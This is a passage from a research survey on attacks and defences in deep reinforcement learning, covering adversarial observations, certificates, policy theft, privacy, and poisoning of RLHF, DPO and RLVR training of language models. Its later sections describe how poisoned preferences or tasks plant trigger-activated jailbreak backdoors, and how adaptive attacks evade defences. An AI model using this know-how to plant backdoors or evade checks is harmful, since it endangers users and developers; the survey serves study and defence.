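This is the gap between the actual error and a straight-line estimate, so it measures how sharply the error curves near s. An attacker has usually searched for the best alteration near one observation. The error can't curve steeply downwards at the alteration they found, because they would then have gone further. Training never tunes ordinary observations this way, so the curvature there tends to be more negative. The defender records the usual range of 𝓛 in clean runs and flags values far outside it.

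Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's detection method computes one gradient and evaluates the policy twice per observation, and the defender doesn't need examples of attacks. The proof behind it assumes that the attacker has found a local optimum, which they admit real attacks don't always do. They tested it against six attack methods, with the threshold set so that 1% of clean observations caused a false alarm. A car that decides ten times a second would average one false alarm every ten seconds. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen say they were the first to investigate detection for deep reinforcement learning, but Lin and colleagues had published a detection method six years earlier.

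The agent also needs a way to respond to an alarm. Schott and colleagues note that detection suits settings where observations arrive continuously and the agent can skip one without acting. A car can probably ignore one bad frame, but ignoring 200 in a row at ten frames per second would mean driving blind for 20 seconds.

### Distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, in which a "student" network imitates a "teacher", for image classifiers in 2016. Both networks compute their probabilities from raw scores z with a temperature T during training:

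pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

A high temperature T gives softer probabilities, so the student network also learns which wrong answers are nearly right. The defender then sets T to 1 when the network is put into use. The defence is based on the assumption that a smoother network with tiny gradients is harder to attack. Papernot and colleagues reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95% to below 0.5% on one network.

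An example with two possible answers shows why the gradients are tiny. Suppose the student learns at T = 20 to give one answer a probability of 0.88. The two answers' scores must then differ by 40, because 40/20 = 2 and a gap of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. At T = 1, the other answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. A computer working at ordinary precision rounds the first probability to 1 and the gradient to 0, so FGSM has no gradient to use in changing the input.

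Demontis and colleagues call distillation relatively unexplored for agents. They describe two methods but give no measurements for either. In Qu and colleagues' method, a teacher guides the student through a special training objective, and the student trains without adversarial examples. In Fischer and colleagues' method, an ordinary Q-network teaches a student policy that also goes through adversarial training. Both methods differ from Papernot's, so the 0.5% figure is not evidence for either.

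### Attackers who know the defence

Carlini and Wagner soon broke defensive distillation. In the example, an attacker who knows about the temperature can divide the scores by 20. This doesn't change which answer has the highest score, but it brings the gradient back from 0 to about 0.1. The alterations that fooled the network still existed, and the defence had only hidden them from attacks that used the final probabilities. Carlini and Wagner's attacks used the raw scores and succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

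Many defences have failed because they interfered with an attack's method without removing the weakness it exploited. Their designers missed this because they tested with attacks written for undefended models. An adaptive attack avoids this problem by targeting the defence as well as the model. Against a detector, for example, the attacker searches for an alteration that changes the agent's action without triggering the alarm.

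Lin and colleagues state that their attacker knew the policy's parameters but not that a detector was present. They suggest that an attacker could evade the detector by starting several frames earlier to corrupt the predictor's input, or by making the predictor itself output a harmful frame. They thought the first method would make the attack easier to notice and knew of no predictor on which the second had worked, but they tested neither. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen did design attacks to evade their own detector, and report that it stayed effective. This is better evidence, although defenders may search less hard for a weakness than an attacker would.

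The survey's table of defences has no column for whether the attacker knew about the defence. It lists Lin and colleagues' attacker as white-box, which is correct but describes only the attacker's knowledge of the policy.

In reinforcement learning, a defence can also fail because the attacker retrains. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested PATROL, a defence against adversarial policies, in StarCraft II. It reports that PATROL's robustness collapsed when the researchers retrained the attackers and changed the density of adversarial agents. The researchers were promoting their own attack and used a small map for this test, but KataGo's defences failed in much the same way when researchers trained new adversaries against them.

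Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether testing has improved. Some researchers now train a new attacker against each finished agent, as in the 2026 tests of RACER. But Wu and colleagues wrote in their 2025 survey that many defences have worked only under controlled conditions, and that defences trained once may become less effective as attacks change. In their revised survey, Demontis and colleagues ask researchers to test defences against adaptive attacks and to report false alarms, delays and recovery after an attack. None of these surveys gives a count of defences tested against adaptive attacks, so they can't show a trend.

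### Certificates for one decision and for a whole run

A certificate avoids the contest between attackers and defenders because it covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has invented. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify agents that use Q-values. (They are a different group from the authors of the 2025 survey.) They adapted randomised smoothing from classifiers to agents. For each action, the agent averages the Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and then takes the action with the highest average Q̃. This action can't change as long as the L₂ norm of the alteration stays below

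r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and q₁ and q₂ are the average Q-values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

Suppose σ is 0.1, keeping the lane has a rescaled value of 0.8 and moving left has 0.5. Then r = 0.05 × (0.84 − 0) = 0.042. In the earlier lane-change example, the attacker moved four readings by 0.06 each. That alteration has an L₂ norm of 0.12, which is larger than r, so the certificate would not cover it. Adding noise raises σ, which increases r, but it also tends to bring the averages closer together, which reduces r, so the designer has to balance the two effects.

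In the Atari game Freeway, agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty reached certified radii above 2.0. A change of that size could turn four pixels from black to white. Pong agents tolerated much less noise. Their certified radius was largest while the ball flew towards the paddle and smallest just after the ball left play, when the choice of action hardly matters.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a guarantee about the total reward. A certificate for one decision guarantees that the action stays the same. If every decision in a run is certified and the environment has no randomness, the whole run stays the same. But if a single decision is uncertified, the certificates put no limit on the loss of reward, however unimportant that decision was.

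Wu and colleagues fill the gap with a search. For a given limit ε, it finds which actions an attacker could cause at each step, follows every resulting branch, and reports the lowest total reward. Two possible actions at each of 30 steps could produce about a billion branches, so the search needs shortcuts, and some searches took four to five days. One agent in Freeway was guaranteed to score at least 2 over 200 steps with alterations of up to 1.2 in every frame. The search requires an environment without randomness, and the guarantee applies to one starting state.

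Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly. The agent adds noise to each observation once and acts on the result, so the method hardly slows it down. If it reaches a certain total reward with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any attack it still does so with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

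where B is the L₂ norm of all the alterations in the run taken together. An agent that wins 95% of rounds is certain to win at least 74% if B equals σ, and 36% if B is twice σ. An attacker who spreads a budget of B = σ evenly over 100 steps can alter each observation by 0.1σ.

The proof must cover an attacker who watches the agent and adapts, for example by saving the budget for the frames that matter. Kumar and colleagues show that in the worst possible environment, such an attacker does no better than one who uses the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. The problem then reduces to shifting one bell curve by B. No better bound is possible without further assumptions about the environment or the policy.

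In Cartpole and in one-round Pong, which lasts about 100 steps, the guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward undefended agents obtained under attack. The certificate was useless for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points. It accounts for the possibility that one alteration ruins all later rewards, but in Pong, losing one point barely affects the next. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later developed a certificate for the average total reward that covers attacks on observations or actions.

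| Certificate | What it promises | Limit on the attacker | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROP, one decision | The same action | Norm of each alteration | 10,000 noisy copies per decision |
| CROP, search | A minimum total reward from one starting state | Norm of each alteration | Hours to days, in advance |
| Policy smoothing | A minimum average total reward | Norm of all alterations together | 10,000 practice runs, in advance |

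The researchers estimate the averages from samples, so the guarantees hold only with high confidence. CROP uses a 95% confidence level for each decision. If each certificate had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all 30 in a 30-step run would be right only 21% of the time. The true figure is probably much higher because the statistical method is conservative, but a designer who wants every decision covered needs a higher confidence level.

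All three certificates cover altered observations only. A driver who brakes hard in front of the car is outside them.

### How realistic the attacker is

Some defenders object that the worst case is too pessimistic. Lin and colleagues think slow attacks may be impractical against robots that operate in real time, so they consider it useful to slow attacks down, even if they remain possible. They also argue that an attacker can't change frames already in the agent's memory.

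Preparing an agent for the worst attack can also make it perform worse when nobody attacks. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) proposes keeping a set of non-dominated policies and adapting the choice among them during use. A policy is non-dominated if no other policy does at least as well against every attack and better against some. In the researchers' tests, this method gave considerably higher rewards than earlier defences when there was no attack, and was more robust against attacks ranging from random noise to the strongest then known. The agent may need time to find the right policy, which could be a problem if an early mistake can cause a collision.

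The argument about speed is weaker than it looks. Demontis and colleagues describe work by Tekgul and colleagues, who agree that computing a new alteration for every state is impractical, so they compute a single one in advance that works in many states. Other attackers have painted patterns on the road, which need no computation while the car is driving. Limits on real attackers are a good reason to add tests with weaker attacks, but the stronger tests are still needed.

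### What the survey concludes about driving

Ten of the 14 driving attacks in the survey target end-to-end systems. These systems have no separate perception, planning and control modules for engineers to check, so a small error in perception can pass unnoticed into the steering. Nearly all the attacks took place in simulators, and Demontis and colleagues found only a few that someone could carry out physically. Most studies ignored sensor noise, weather and the time available to compute an attack.

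Demontis et al. (2022) found few attacks on cooperative driving, in which vehicles exchange information, and a serious lack of research on its security. In one attack, colluding vehicles shorten their journeys by reporting themselves several times to a system that controls traffic lights.

According to the survey, researchers have evaluated only two defences for driving, CROP on a straight road and a multi-agent method at a junction. This seems to be an undercount, because the survey's own table includes two more, by He and colleagues and by Wang and Aouf, whose titles present them as methods for autonomous driving. Researchers had not tried any of the defences on a real vehicle, which the survey attributes partly to a cost of more than $20,000 per car.

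Demontis and colleagues want defences that use hardware already in the car, work alongside its other components and don't delay its reactions. They prefer methods applied in training, because detectors need time while the car is driving, and they class CROP as a training method. But CROP, like detectors, does most of its computation while the car is driving. In the CROP paper's tests, evaluating 10,000 noisy copies of one observation took between two and nine seconds, while a car that decides ten times a second has a tenth of a second for each decision. The driving test was also simpler than the setting of Yang and colleagues' attack. The agent received 25 numbers giving the positions and speeds of five vehicles instead of raw sensor data, episodes lasted at most 30 steps, and the search for a guaranteed reward covered only ten steps.

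For the car that leaves its lane, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's detector is more practical, since it needs little computation and doesn't have to predict traffic. A designer could combine it with a policy trained to resist small alterations. The designer would still have to decide what the car does after an alarm, and test the combination in traffic against an attacker who knows about both the detector and the policy's training.

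## Surveys of privacy in reinforcement learning

An attacker can also learn secrets from an agent without making it misbehave. The owner of a delivery robot may want to protect its policy, the floor plans of the buildings it trained in, the data of the people it served, and the reward function, which shows what the owner values. NIST's four classes of privacy attack cover some of these secrets, but they were designed for predictive models in general. Two surveys discuss privacy at greater length than the surveys of manipulation do.

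### Two ways to divide the subject

*New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, Ye and colleagues) divides the literature into security and privacy, then sorts each half by the part of the MDP involved: states and actions, the environment, or the reward function. This scheme treats the environment and the reward function as separate secrets to protect. But the survey has no section on policy theft, because a policy is not part of an MDP.

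The survey's privacy half is mostly about defences. Of the 12 papers in its privacy summary table, only one describes an attack, and at least three have little to do with secrecy. Fu and colleagues, for example, wanted to learn reward functions that still work when the environment changes.

*Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, Ye and colleagues, *ACM Computing Surveys*, 2024) organises the field by technique instead. It covers attacks on single agents, attacks on groups of agents and privacy attacks, then the defences. It divides privacy protection into encryption, differential privacy and policy confusion, which means acting in ways that mislead an observer. It also cites the main papers on policy theft, so it is a good starting point for readers interested in that topic.

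### Stealing a policy by imitation

An attacker can copy the policy of someone else's agent through imitation learning, such as behavioural cloning, with that agent as the demonstrator. This is a passive attack in Behzadan and Munir's terms, because the attacker only has to observe the agent.

Behzadan and Hsu (2019) had already copied agents by imitation in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* when Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, called their attack the first of its kind on deep reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues added a first step in which the attacker works out which algorithm trained the victim. This matters because a copy trained with the wrong algorithm rarely performed as well as the victim.

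The researchers trained 50 agents with each of five algorithms and recorded 50 action sequences from each agent. They then trained a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, to identify the algorithm from the actions alone. On Cart-pole its accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 20% for random guessing. The 82.4% may be too high, because the researchers split the sequences at random, so sequences from the same agent could appear in both the training and test sets. In a stricter test on new agents whose networks had an extra layer, accuracy was 71.6%.

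The attacker then trains the copy with generative adversarial imitation learning. A second network learns to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the victim's, and the copy learns to act in ways that the network misclassifies as the victim's. The attacker repeats this until the copy earns as much reward as the victim. In Cart-pole, copies matched the victim's full reward, but this is weak evidence of copying because anyone can train a good Cart-pole agent. Better evidence is that a copy of a PPO agent had nearly the same action probabilities as the victim in 97% of states, while an agent trained from scratch with the same algorithm behaved quite differently.

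Chen and colleagues say that copying an agent takes about as much computation as training a new one, and the attacker must also train the agents used to recognise the algorithm. For a task this simple, theft is therefore worthwhile mainly for someone who wants this particular agent's behaviour, for instance to attack it.

### Attacking the original through the copy

The copy can serve as the substitute model in a transfer attack. The attacker knows all of the copy's parameters, so they can run FGSM on it and show the altered observation to the victim. How well this works depends on how often the copy's gradient and the victim's have the same sign.

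In the earlier lane-change example, the attacker had to move four readings by just over 0.05 each to close a Q-gap of 0.1. Suppose the copy has the wrong sign for one reading. Three moves of size ε then narrow the gap by 0.5ε each and the fourth widens it by 0.5ε, so the total reduction is ε instead of 2ε. The attacker can still use a white-box attack with this imperfect copy, but has to move each reading by more than 0.1.

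Behzadan and Hsu tested this on Cart-pole. They trained each copy on 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 recorded transitions, then let it practise in the attacker's own version of the environment. They then used FGSM with ε = 0.01 on each copy. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 500, at which the alteration also changed the victim's action. A2C is a close relative of A3C.

| Victim's algorithm | 1,000 transitions | 2,500 transitions | 5,000 transitions |
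|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3 | 78 | 175 |
| A2C | 22 | 151 | 156 |
| PPO | 75 | 113 | 174 |

With five thousand transitions, which is only ten full runs of the game, the attacker could change about a third of the victim's actions. The paper doesn't report a white-box result for comparison, or how much reward the victim lost because of these changes. The attacker also saw the victim's rewards, which an outsider often can't see.

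An attacker can also use the copy to decide when to interfere. In another experiment, Behzadan and Hsu used the copy's Q-values to train a second agent to choose those moments. With between six and eleven interventions per run, the victims lost more than 475 of a possible 500 points. Behzadan and Hsu assumed that every alteration produced the intended action, so the result measures the value of good timing more than the strength of a complete attack.

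Chen and colleagues found that adversarial examples for Pong transferred better from a copy of the victim that used the same algorithm than from agents trained with other algorithms. They didn't compare the copy with an independently trained agent that used the victim's algorithm, so the advantage may come from identifying the algorithm rather than from imitating the victim. Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that adversarial examples transfer better between agents trained with the same algorithm supports this explanation.

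### Working out where an agent trained

An agent's behaviour can also reveal its training environment. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a DQN agent to cross a small grid with obstacles, using a view from above. When they removed the obstacles, the agent still took the route that had avoided them. It had memorised the map, so someone who had never seen the map could learn about it from the agent's actions.

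Their first attack searches for a floor plan that would explain the agent's behaviour. Each candidate map T gets a score:

Score(T) = Σ Δ( π(s), π_T(s) )

The sum is over states, π is the victim's policy and π_T is the best policy for the candidate map. Δ is 1 if the two policies agree in state s and 0 otherwise. A genetic algorithm keeps the maps with the highest scores, combines pairs of them, changes a few cells at random and repeats.

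Pan and colleagues tried this on 20 maps of 7 × 7 cells, with agents that sensed distances in eight directions.

| What the attacker saw | Cells recovered by the attack | Cells recovered by random search |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's action probabilities | 95.83% | 68.55% |
| Only the chosen action (DQN) | 89.55% | 61.31% |

The best result is equivalent to about 47 of the 49 cells. The second row is closer to a real attack, because an outsider who watches a robot sees its actions but not its probabilities. The attacker also knew the reward function, the outer walls and some building rules, such as walls being one cell thick. A real building would have far more possible layouts.

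The second attack requires the attacker to have a list of possible environments. The attacker trains agents in each one, records how well every agent does in all of them, and trains a classifier on the results. In 94.3% of cases, the classifier identified which of five levels of road friction a driving agent had trained on. For the Hopper robot, it picked the right one of six configurations 81.3% of the time.

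Pan and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that agents able to cope with many environments would reveal less about any one of them. If they are right, some of the training methods in Schott and colleagues' survey might protect privacy as well as performance.

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether particular data were used in training. It clearly applies to offline reinforcement learning, where the fixed data set might be the treatment histories of a hospital's patients, although Pan and colleagues thought it didn't apply to single data points in reinforcement learning because the agent collects its data as it learns. An attacker can test whether the training data included a whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. The attacker usually trains similar agents on known data, learns how they respond to trajectories they have and haven't seen, and looks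 for the same difference in the victim. Because the steps of a trajectory depend on one another, they can give the attacker clues that isolated records would not. Gomrokchi and colleagues, whose 2021 paper Mo and colleagues cite, describe such attacks as surprisingly effective.

### Differential privacy and its cost

The limit that differential privacy places on the effect of a single record has an exact form. A randomised algorithm M is ε-differentially private if

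Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ]

for every set of outputs S and every two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely.

For an agent that recommends medical treatment, a record would be everything that one patient contributes. The ordinary definition of differential privacy is too strict here, because a recommendation has to depend on the patient who receives it. Lei and colleagues describe two variants. Joint differential privacy lets a trusted central agent see everyone's data, but limits what other patients can learn about one patient from their own recommendations. In local differential privacy, patients don't have to trust the central agent, because their own devices add noise to the data before sending it.

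According to the survey, Vietri and colleagues designed the first reinforcement learning algorithm with both joint differential privacy and a bound on lost reward. Their agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state and which states followed, adds random noise to the counts, and plans with the noisy counts.

A simplified calculation shows how much the noise reduces accuracy. Suppose 10,000 patients receive a drug, each either recovers or doesn't, and ε is 0.1. If the central agent adds noise once, to the total number of recoveries, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 patients. This shifts the estimated recovery rate by about 0.14 percentage points, less than the ordinary sampling error of up to 0.5 points. If each patient instead adds noise of that size to their own result, the errors only partly cancel, and the estimate is off by about 14 points. The agent then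 can't tell a good drug from a slightly better one, and keeps prescribing the worse one. Reducing the error to one point would take about two million patients.

Real algorithms need more noise than this, because each patient affects many counts and the agent keeps updating its policy. Lei and colleagues report that Chowdhury and Zhou proved sublinear regret for both variants, meaning the average reward lost per episode shrinks towards zero over time. This guarantee is of little use to a hospital with few patients, because most of the loss comes early. Lei and colleagues give no measurements of lost reward, so a designer can't use their survey to choose ε.

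Differential privacy also doesn't protect every secret. Prakash and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, on policies trained with differential privacy. Lei and colleagues report that the error in the recovered rewards didn't depend on ε, so stronger privacy for the policy didn't hide the reward function any better. If each record is one training run, differential privacy protects a floor plan poorly too, because every run took place in the same building and removing one hardly changes what the agent learned.

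Encryption can protect data during training. Sakuma and colleagues encrypted Q-values so that several parties can add them up without decrypting them. This hides each party's data from the others, but anyone who can watch the finished agent can still try to infer private information from its actions.

### Making theft harder, or provable

An owner can make an agent harder to copy by adding randomness to its actions. Behzadan and Hsu propose choosing at random among actions whose expected loss is below a set limit. Suppose a car can keep its lane (worth 10), slow down (worth 9) or move left (worth −8). A limit of 2 would let it choose between keeping its lane and slowing down. The algorithm printed in their paper has the inequality reversed, so the car would choose between keeping its lane and moving left. Behzadan and Hsu didn't test their defence. Chen and colleagues suggest others, including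 looking for suspicious patterns of queries and keeping the training algorithm secret, but didn't test them either.

A watermark is meant to help the owner of a policy prove theft, but it doesn't prevent it. Behzadan and Hsu, for example, trained policies to give distinctive responses to secret states. Chen and colleagues built watermarks of this design into Cart-pole agents, using five states that never occur in the normal game. They gave the agent a reward of 1 for each correct response, and ended the run with a reward of −1 after a wrong one.

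Copies made by imitation performed as well as the originals in the normal game but didn't reproduce the watermark, because the attacker never sees the victim in the secret states. Such a watermark can identify someone who copied the policy file, but not someone who watched the agent and imitated it. To survive imitation, a watermark has to affect the agent's behaviour in ordinary states, where it may reduce the agent's reward and an attacker may notice it.

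### Removing a training environment

Suppose the owner of a building withdraws permission to use its floor plan after a robot has trained there. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that the robot's policy may still reveal the plan even after the stored copy is deleted. The developer could train a new robot without that building, but this is expensive. Reinforcement unlearning tries to remove an environment's influence from an existing policy while keeping the agent's performance elsewhere.

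Lei and colleagues' survey doesn't cover this problem, but two of its authors, Dayong Ye and Tianqing Zhu, later worked on it with others in *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2025). One of their methods gradually erases what the agent learned in the unwanted environment. The other poisons that environment so that the agent replaces what it learned with false knowledge. They then test whether an inference attack can still recover the environment from the agent's behaviour.

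A better way to test whether an agent has forgotten a building it trained in is to compare it with an agent that never trained there. That agent might still find its way around reasonably well, so poor performance is not sufficient evidence of forgetting. Unusually poor performance in one building may also reveal that someone made the agent forget it. Unlearning doesn't affect copies of the policy that an attacker made beforehand.

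## Surveys of attacks on language models trained with reinforcement learning

Most of the agents in the earlier surveys play games, control robots or drive cars. Developers now also use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training language models. The model is the policy, the prompt is the observation, and the answer is the action. Attackers can poison rewards and plant backdoors here too, but surveys of language-model security mostly come from a separate literature and sort attacks differently.

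### Two training pipelines

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example conversations. Reinforcement learning starts from a saved copy of the resulting model, called a checkpoint.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, describe the older of the two pipelines, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the chosen ones come out higher. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y to y′ is

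P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp( r(x, y′) − r(x, y) ))

so a lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model to increase

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL term measures how far the policy π has moved from the checkpoint π₀, and β determines how much that movement costs.

The newer pipeline, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), has no reward model. A program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem or by running tests on code. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and gives answer i the advantage

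Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( their standard deviation )

If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and becomes more likely, while each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58 and becomes less likely.

An attacker could act at five points in these pipelines.

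| Point of attack | What the attacker changes | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | The answers people compare, or the labels that say which is better | A paid annotator, or someone who adds to a public data set |
| Reward model | Its scores, through poisoned preferences or altered parameters | The same people, or the publisher of a ready-made reward model |
| Starting checkpoint | What the model already does before reinforcement learning | Someone who poisons earlier training data or publishes a base model |
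| Training environment | The tasks, the checking program, or the tools and servers the model uses | A supplier of tasks, or the owner of a server the model contacts |
| Inputs at deployment | What the finished model reads | A user, or the author of a web page or email |

### How the surveys divide the subject

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers language models that use tools, keep memories and work with other agents. Chu classifies each attack by layer and timescale. The seven layers are the foundation model, reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of outside components, and governance. The timescale can be one model call, one session or several sessions. A fourth timescale class covers attacks hidden in the model's weights or training data, and harm with no identifiable payload.

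A designer can use the grid to decide where a defence belongs. A slightly altered input requires a change to the model, while a false document in an agent's memory requires better control of the memory, though many surveys would call both "adversarial inputs". Chu sorted 116 papers into the grid's 28 cells, placing some in more than one cell, for a total of 144 assignments. Only nine of these, or 6.3%, concern the two slowest kinds of attack on the top three layers, where Chu finds the most severe threats. One person did all the sorting, and Chu warns that the count in any cell could be off by one.

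The survey is less useful for the reinforcement learning stage. Under Chu's rules, a backdoor in the weights belongs to the foundation layer and the fourth time class, whether the attacker poisoned web text, preference labels or training tasks. Chu searched for "poisoning" but not for "reinforcement learning", "reward" or "preference", and excluded adversarial machine learning on other kinds of model. The results therefore omit the literature on game-playing and control agents.

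*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) is a better guide to this stage because it has a section on reinforcement learning and alignment. It describes Rando and Tramèr's attack and two others. In RankPoison, the attacker changes preference labels, and in BadGPT, a trigger makes the reward model give high scores to wrong answers. The survey calls Rando and Tramèr's attack the first to exploit RLHF, but Rando and Tramèr cite BadGPT as earlier work. *RLHFPoison* (2023), the paper that introduced RankPoison, cites research on reward poisoning in other kinds of reinforcement learning and notes that its effect on preference data had received little study.

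The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues includes a diagram of the RLHF pipeline but doesn't classify attacks by pipeline step. For example, false preference labels and false web pages both count as data poisoning. The taxonomy treats RLHF mainly as a safety measure that attackers try to undo. Its index of attacks on generative AI lists backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy but not under misuse, although the purpose of a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals is to enable misuse.

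The index also shows roughly which attacks the two kinds of system share. It lists data poisoning and backdoors under both predictive and generative AI, evasion only under predictive AI, and prompt injection only under generative AI.

### Prompt injection

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) divides prompt injection into direct and indirect, much as NIST does, and lists jailbreaking alongside them. The categories overlap because the goal of jailbreaking is to get a model to produce content that its safety training should prevent, and prompt injection is often the method used.

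The most specialised survey is *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), which covers 78 papers on attacks and defences. It sorts attacks by whether people wrote the hostile text using rules of thumb or a program optimised it. It sorts defences by whether they filter the text, change the model or monitor what the agent does. These categories apply however the model was trained. In tests of eight defences, text filters needed few resources but failed against more sophisticated attacks.

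### Poisoned preferences

Rando and Tramèr studied a dishonest annotator who writes harmful prompts containing a secret trigger word and labels the more harmful answer as better. The annotator wants a model that behaves safely unless a request contains the trigger. To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr altered part of an existing set of 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. With 0.5% of the data poisoned (about 212 comparisons), a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the harmless answer higher in 43% of test pairs with the trigger, down from 73%. Poisoning 5% of the data lowered the rate to 28%. On prompts without the trigger, the rate stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would have missed the attack.

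Corrupting the language model itself was much harder. After one round of PPO, the backdoor worked only if the attacker had poisoned at least 5% of the data, or more than 2,000 comparisons. Rando and Tramèr think this is probably impractical. The attacker can't choose what the model writes during PPO, so the model has to produce harmful answers by itself before the reward model can reward them. The weaker attacker in TrojDRL faced the same problem and had to wait for the game-playing agent to try the target action.

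The 5% threshold isn't firm, because the attack succeeded with 3% poisoned when training went through the prompts twice or when the attacker targeted only one topic. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that developers use the same prompts for the reward model and PPO, and that nobody checks the labels. They suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another compare the answers, but they didn't test this.

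Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, used no trigger. Their attacker adds comparisons to a public data set so that the model will praise or criticise a target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. The added comparisons made up 1% of one data set and 4.6% of another, and some of the same answers also went into the fine-tuning data. In 80% to 95% of cases, poisoned reward models scored an answer with the attacker's message higher than the one people had originally chosen.

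The researchers then trained the language model using Best-of-N. For each prompt, the language model wrote 32 answers, the reward model picked the best, and the language model learned from the chosen answers. The researchers counted an attack as a success if the attacker's message had become more frequent after three rounds and appeared in at least 10% of answers. Of the 24 combinations of target, sentiment and data set, 18 were successes. Praise appeared in at least 95% of answers in ten of twelve cases. In five of the cases involving criticism, the message appeared in 3% of answers or fewer.

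This looks like a stronger attack than Rando and Tramèr's, but the two results are hard to compare. Best-of-N is simpler than PPO, the attacker also poisoned the fine-tuning data, and the researchers tested only one language model, with 11 billion parameters. A model that mentions Coca-Cola in nearly every answer would be easy to notice. Baumgärtner and colleagues propose a defence, which is to get the reward model's data and the fine-tuning data from separate sources. In a simulation, a clean reward model rarely chose poisoned answers until most of the available answers contained the message. The researchers did not retrain the language model with the clean reward model, which would have been a fuller test.

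### Removing the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) as an implicit reward. Each comparison is weighted by the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite preference, calculated with the formula for P. If the harmless answer's implicit reward is already 2 points higher than the other answer's, a correct label has a weight of 0.12 and a swapped label has a weight of 0.88. Swapping the labels that the model predicts most confidently should therefore do the most damage.

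Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested this with the same preference data as Rando and Tramèr. Their attacker trains a model on clean data, uses it to find the comparisons with the largest gaps, swaps their labels and adds a trigger. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned model's answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the ratings for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data.

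| Share of data poisoned | Random comparisons | Selected comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a selected 0.5% of the data did about as much harm as poisoning a random 4%. On a second measure, based on a clean reward model, the selected poisoning did slightly less harm. Rando and Tramèr had found that choosing the most harmful examples made little difference to their reward models. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two training stages offer some protection that DPO lacks.

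The selective attack needs more knowledge than a dishonest annotator would normally have. The best comparisons to poison for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for Mistral and Gemma, so an attacker who prepares the data using the wrong model loses much of the advantage. Even with selection, the attacker had to poison about 25% of the data when there was no trigger.

Defences from image classification did poorly. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to find the poisoned comparisons from the network's internal representations, its gradients and its errors. The most successful filter, which removed the 10% of comparisons with the lowest error, caught about 60% of the poisoned comparisons that had been deliberately selected but missed most of those chosen at random.

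### Poisoned tasks with an honest checker

*Hail to the Thief* (2025), a study of attacks on decentralised GRPO, points out that attackers cannot poison a reward model where rewards are verifiable. They can still poison the tasks. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), Guo, Shi and colleagues added 200 prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 tasks without changing the program that checks answers. The prompts combined an ordinary task with a harmful request, and a model that refused earned no reward. Safety-trained models still occasionally answer harmful requests, and GRPO made those answers more likely whenever they earned a reward.

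Across five models and three kinds of task, the average success rate of the triggered attack rose from 14% before training to 69% afterwards. Models trained only on clean tasks stayed at about 15%. The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on ordinary tasks. 200 prompts were enough regardless of the size of the training set.

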